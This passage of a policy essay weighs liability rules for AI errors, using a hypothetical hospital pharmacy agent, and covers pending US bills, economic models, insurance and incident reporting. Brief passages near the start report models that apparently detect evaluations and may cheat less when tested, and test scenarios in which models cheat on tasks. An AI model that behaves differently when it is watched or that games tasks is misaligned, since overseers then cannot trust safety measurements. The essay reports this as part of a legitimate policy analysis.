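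A low score may also overstate how safe a model is. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a November 2026 review, reports more signs that the model detected that it was being evaluated. If a model cheats less when it detects a test, the alternative design may be less safe in ordinary use than its score suggests. Järviniemi and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining why newer Anthropic models attacked less often.

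A ranking also fails to show which design choice made the difference. The Benavides plaintiffs could point to a specific feature that Tesla might have added. A patient who compares two models has shown only that one behaved better, perhaps because of its training data, its instructions or the software around it. A court might accept the better model as a complete alternative, much as it might accept a rival truck with a stronger axle. But a court that wanted to know what the developer should have changed would need evidence from inside the company.

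Gray Swan's scenarios also involve cheating on a task, which differs from proposing a wrong dose in a hospital pharmacy. And a model's failure rate doesn't show how often people catch its failures. Suppose overseers catch 10% of the rare, subtle failures of a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs, but 90% of the obvious failures of one that cheats in 4.1%. Undetected failures would then occur in 0.72% of the first model's runs and 0.41% of the second's. These catch rates are invented, but without real ones nobody can tell which model is safer with a person checking it.

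For the pharmacy, a more useful comparison would give two models the same patient records at the same pace, with the same pharmacists checking the results. The hospital could run this comparison before choosing a model, but the developer of one model may not have the right to test a competitor's this way. Published comparisons can therefore also count against deployers. If the hospital picked a model with a known high failure rate because it was cheap, the patient could argue that the hospital was careless, even if the developer had disclosed everything it knew.

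## Rival rules for dividing responsibility

A court that can tell a flaw in the model from a mistake by the hospital still needs a rule for who pays. One option is to copy the rule from aviation and medical devices. The argument for copying it has four steps:

1. In aviation and medical devices, the designer answers for foreseeable human failure within the intended use, and the operator answers for its own staffing, training and departures from instructions.
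2. This division works because makers define the use and test how people perform, operators employ qualified people, and both report incidents.
3. Frontier AI meets these conditions or could be made to meet them.
4. Courts and legislators should therefore divide responsibility for AI in the same way.

### Weak points in the argument from precedent

The verdicts do not follow one pattern, which is a problem for the first premise. Juries put 25% of the blame on two suppliers after the Cali crash and 33% on Tesla in *Benavides*. The Minnesota court refused to make Cirrus liable for a missing flight lesson, while the Washington court gave Intuitive a new duty to warn hospitals. One French court acquitted Airbus and another convicted it over the same crash.

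But these cases are more consistent about what each party did wrong than about how much it should pay. Courts and juries that blamed a maker mostly cited its product or its information, such as a navigation database or a missing cockpit message. Those that blamed an operator cited its training, its supervision or the reports it had ignored. The Cirrus ruling is an exception, because the maker had promised the lesson and still owed the families nothing in tort. The first premise therefore describes fairly well who usually has which duty, but it can't be used to set each party's percentage of responsibility.

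The second premise makes a causal claim that is hard to prove. Flying is safe for many reasons, including duplicate hardware, and pilots have a motive that pharmacists lack, since they die in the crash too. The conditions also failed to prevent the disasters described earlier. A defender can reply that in those cases a condition was not met: Boeing's simulator test left out the alerts, and Airbus and Air France did not act on what crews had reported. That is decent evidence that the conditions matter, but weaker evidence that meeting them is enough to prevent disasters.

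The third premise looks false for a general-purpose model, which has no single use and no known group of users, but more plausible for a particular product built on one. The pharmacy agent does one job, licensed pharmacists check it, and the hospital could measure within days how often they catch its errors, although nobody has a clear duty to do so. This argument does not work for an agent with an open-ended task and internet access. For example, nobody could have trained or tested the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code.

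Even if the first three premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because a pilot flies the aircraft, while an AI overseer might only approve the AI's actions. Fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command. A critic could say that a check this weak is not a real check and that the developer should pay for every error. But under the aviation rule, a developer that relied on such a check without testing it could be at fault.

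A harder case is an overdose for which nobody is at fault. The model is as accurate as any on the market, the pace of work is sensible, and a careful pharmacist still misses the error. A rule that only divides fault gives that patient no compensation. In aviation, the no-fault part of the Montreal Convention covers such cases separately. Copying only aviation's division of responsibility between maker and operator would leave out this protection for victims.

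### The deployer pays by default

The simplest alternative is to make the organisation that uses the system pay. AI developers already try to shift liability to deployers through their standard contracts. The main argument for this rule is that the deployer chose the task, sets the pace and is easy for the victim to find. In the pharmacy case, the hospital would pay the whole $10 million, even if the model had misread a kidney result. That would give the hospital a strong reason to slow down the approvals.

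The effect on the developer is less obvious. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a single manufacturer that chooses an algorithm's accuracy and price. A user buys the algorithm, sees its prediction and decides how much effort to put into judging the case. A wrong decision can injure a third party, who cannot control the risk. In the model, the law splits the loss between manufacturer and user in a fixed proportion, both can always afford to pay, and courts cannot observe the user's effort.

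If the user knows how accurate the algorithm is, the best rule in this model is to make the user pay all the damages. The developer never pays a patient under this rule, but it still has a reason to improve the algorithm because it can charge more for a more accurate one. Suppose that a missed error costs the hospital $1,000 on average, as in the earlier calculation, and that the pharmacist catches 60% of the wrong orders. The 1.2 errors that get through each shift then cost $1,200. An algorithm with half the error rate would save the hospital $600 a shift, so the hospital would pay up to $600 a shift more for it.

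This fails if the hospital cannot tell the better model from the worse one. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study a developer whose investment in accuracy is hidden from the user. The user will pay only for the accuracy it expects, whatever the developer spent. A developer that owes victims nothing therefore invests nothing, and sells a model no better than freely available technology allows. If accuracy is public, user liability again gives the best result. Hospitals that test models before buying, or outside testers that publish error rates, could therefore restore much of the lost investment without any change in the law.

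Over-reliance is a separate problem, because a buyer can have the right figures and still trust the AI too much. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, a user who overestimates the AI's accuracy makes too little effort. The manufacturer invests too little when users underestimate an improvement, because they won't pay its full value, and too much when they overestimate it.

Moving some liability to the manufacturer can then help, but not always. A manufacturer that shares the loss has a direct reason to improve accuracy. But users become less careful as the algorithm improves, which raises the manufacturer's costs, and also because they now pay less themselves. Under some conditions, the manufacturer would respond by making the algorithm less accurate.

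The bias has a stronger effect through the user's effort when it is large relative to the true error rate. For example, a pharmacist who thinks a model is right 99.9% of the time, when it is right 99.5% of the time, is off by only 0.4 percentage points, but that is 80% of the true error rate.

This model fits the pharmacy imperfectly because the user's effort reveals whether acting on a correct prediction would be worthwhile, while a pharmacist mainly has to notice when the prediction is wrong. The model by De Chiara and colleagues fits better, because the user can pay to check the output and has some chance of catching a mistake. Both papers are theoretical and assume a single developer, so neither shows how competition would affect the results.

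### The developer is strictly liable

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

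The most detailed American proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin (Democrat, Illinois) and Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, a point on which American courts have disagreed. Victims could sue in federal court over careless design, poor warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue without proving carelessness if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

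In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Senator Josh Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. If such a car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, Durbin said that lawsuits would force companies to develop products "with safety in mind".

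The economic models partly support Durbin's argument. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, a liable developer invests in accuracy, but the user may check less because someone else will pay. Professionals may still check to protect their reputation, and a pharmacist could also lose their licence. If users become better at catching mistakes, a liable developer may invest less in accuracy, even when the extra accuracy would have been worth its cost.

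The best rule in this model can therefore change as AI improves. Making the user liable can be the better choice only while it leads to checks that are worth their cost. Suppose each check takes a minute of the pharmacist's time, which costs $1. If one order in 200 is wrong, a check that catches 60% of errors prevents an average loss of $3 per order. If one in 2,000 is wrong, the same check prevents a loss of 30 cents, and a hospital that counted only these costs would stop checking. Developer liability then does better in the model because only that rule still gives anyone a reason to improve the system.

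The AI LEAD Act is more lenient towards deployers than towards developers. A deployer becomes liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise a court must dismiss the deployer from the case as long as the developer is in court and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay in its place. The bill would also void contract terms that "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability, which might include the $300,000 cap in the earlier example. The National Law Review questions the fairness of applying the bill to new lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law.

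The hypothetical hospital could not rely on this leniency, because it built the agent and the bill treats anyone who designs an AI system for their own use as a developer. The patient could therefore sue the hospital over the missing dose limit, and could sue the model's developer if the model had misread a kidney result.

The court would, however, dismiss a hospital that had bought a finished agent, even though the hospital itself chose to approve an order a minute. Approving orders at that pace is not a modification, and it is hard to call it intentional misuse unless the instructions set a slower pace. The patient could probably still sue the hospital for negligence in a state court, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

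### The developer is shielded if it disclosed the limits

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed nearly the opposite in June 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must:

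- publish a model card, which describes the training data, the tests, the system's performance and its limits;
- publish the model specification, meaning the standing instructions and guiding documents that shape the system's behaviour, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

The developer must update this material within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. It loses the immunity if a late update causes harm. The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, explains that professionals would keep their legal duty to verify the system's outputs and stand behind their advice.

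The proposal has some economic logic, because user liability works well in both models if buyers know how accurate the product is, and the bill pairs that liability with disclosure. But the disclosures may not contain the figures buyers need. A model card must report performance only as rigorously as "industry peers" do, so a developer can report little if the rest of the industry does the same. The developer must document known limitations but does not have to find out how often its model gets a dose wrong, or how often pharmacists notice. It could also leave a flaw in place that would be cheap to fix, provided it described the flaw and was not reckless. The bill would override state claims, as full FDA approval does for a medical device, but no agency would review the product first.

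In the pharmacy, the developer might lose its immunity because of the pace of review the hospital chose. The bill defines a learned professional as someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools, and a patient's lawyer could argue that nobody does so at one order a minute. That risk would at least give the developer a reason to watch how its customers staff their reviews.

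If the shield applied, the developer would pay nothing. The hospital might have to cover the developer's 30% share ($3 million), or the patient might lose that money, depending on how the state treats an immune company's fault. The hospital might also claim the shield, since it designed the agent and could publish the agent's specification, but it would presumably still be liable for its pharmacist's negligence.

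De Chiara and colleagues analyse a rule that reverses this arrangement. The developer pays if the user checked the output; otherwise the user pays. This gives users a strong reason to check, sometimes too strong, because they may check only to shift the liability. It also requires a court to establish that a real check took place, and a log of 600 clicks would be poor proof of that.

Congress appears to have passed neither Senate bill. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists Lummis's bill as still before the Senate Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the Durbin and Hawley bill as before the Judiciary Committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so a senator would have to reintroduce them. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which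 deals with intimate images published without consent.

Democrats will control Congress from January and plan bills to clarify when AI companies are liable, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan is among those preparing one. These bills are unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president, because he could veto them and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. A bill shielding developers from liability would probably be harder to pass in a Democratic Congress.

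### Both companies are liable and settle their shares later

The European Union's product liability directive comes closest to this rule. Its supporters stress that an injured person cannot take the system apart to find out which company failed. The patient would collect the $10 million from whichever company was easier to sue, and the two companies would then argue about how much each owed.

Each company would have a reason to check that the other was careful and could pay. The drawback is a second dispute, which a contract may already have decided in the developer's favour. Sharing a loss can also weaken each party's incentive to prevent it if the shares are fixed in advance. If the developer could prevent the overdose by spending $4 million, that would be worth doing to avoid a $10 million loss. But a developer that expected to pay only its $3 million share would save money by doing nothing.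 De Chiara and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a larger share for the user improves checking but discourages investment in accuracy.

### Each company pays for what it could control

A rule based on control sets each party's share of responsibility by its power to prevent the harm, instead of using fixed shares. If the developer could have prevented the overdose for $4 million and chose not to, its share goes up. The rule also answers Botero Arcila's objection to blaming a human who had little power to prevent the error.

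Hawley has proposed a version of this rule for AI agents that hack into computer systems. Roll Call reports that his bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill, which he introduced with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, covers both civil and criminal liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It would not help the pharmacy patient, whose case did not involve hacking. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes another idea under discussion in the Senate, a duty for developers to design against "catastrophic risks". That duty is also too narrow, since such risks would hardly include one patient's overdose.

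In the pharmacy case, the developer would be responsible for a model that misread decimal points and for hiding an error rate it knew about. The hospital would be responsible for the pace of work and the missing dose limit. The pharmacist would be responsible for not looking at the screen, though the hospital would normally pay any damages.

This rule is hard to apply because control often overlaps. The developer could see 600 approvals a shift in its usage records, and the hospital could have added software to catch a misread result. Courts would also have to decide how accurate a model should have been. Obidzinski and Oytana doubt that courts can do this well, because the developer knows more than the court about what was feasible, and its real investment is hard to observe. The rule therefore depends more on good records than the others do.

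The table compares the rules in their pure form for a case in which a defect in the model contributed to the overdose, the shares of fault are the same as before, both companies can pay and no contract changes the result.

| Rule | Patient collects from | Hospital's final cost | Developer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays by default | Hospital | $10 million | None |
| Developer strictly liable | Developer | None | $10 million |
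| Developer shielded | Hospital | $7 million to $10 million | None |
| Both liable, shares settled later | Either company | $7 million | $3 million |
| Each pays for what it controlled | Each for its own share | $7 million | $3 million |

The last two rows differ only if one company can't pay, in which case joint liability protects the patient better. A legislature could combine the two rules by letting the patient collect from either company and using control to set the final shares.

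### Insurance

None of these rules compensates the patient if the company that owes the money cannot pay. Both economic papers assume that everyone can pay, and De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the best rule would change otherwise. Obidzinski and Oytana cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, in which the user pays as much as it can and the manufacturer covers at least part of the shortfall. Under the AI LEAD Act, the deployer instead stands in for an insolvent developer. The deployer may then seek reimbursement, but a claim against an insolvent company may be worth little.

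Compulsory insurance is a more direct solution. The Montreal Convention also requires countries to make their airlines carry adequate cover for passengers' claims. Neither Senate bill has a similar requirement for AI.

An insurer would need to know what share of wrong orders the pharmacists catch. With one shift a day and a 60% catch rate, about 438 wrong orders get through each year, and at $1,000 each the expected loss is $438,000. With a 95% catch rate, it is about $55,000. An insurer that doesn't know which figure is right has to charge for the higher loss, exclude AI from the policy or guess. A lower premium for hospitals that measure their catch rate would give them a reason to run the test, which no current law clearly requires. A flat premium would discourage testing, because a careless hospital would pay no more than a careful one.

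### Incident reporting

A single hospital cannot learn much about rare disasters from its own experience. In the earlier calculation, one missed error in 10,000 causes a $10 million injury. At 438 missed errors a year, the invented hospital would have such an injury about once in 23 years. A thousand similar hospitals using the same model would have about 44 a year in total. Only someone who collected their reports could tell that the injuries formed a pattern and were not isolated mistakes by pharmacists.

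Liability can discourage those reports, because a report of a near miss is also evidence that the company knew of the danger. Aviation has partly solved this for individuals. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation.

The RISE Act could make the problem worse for companies, because its 30-day deadline for disclosing a new failure mode starts when the developer "discovers" it. A developer that never looked for failures would therefore never face the deadline. Congress could fix this by requiring hospitals to report wrong proposals to the developer and starting the 30 days when a report arrives.

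Some members of Congress want more reporting. At the September hearing, Senator Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked witnesses about legislation on incident reporting. In October, according to Claims Journal, Democratic leaders of House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools acted in ways their designers did not intend. Such requests are aimed at agents that break into computer systems. An overdose that a pharmacist rejects would probably not count, although the invented hospital would have more than 600 such rejections a year.
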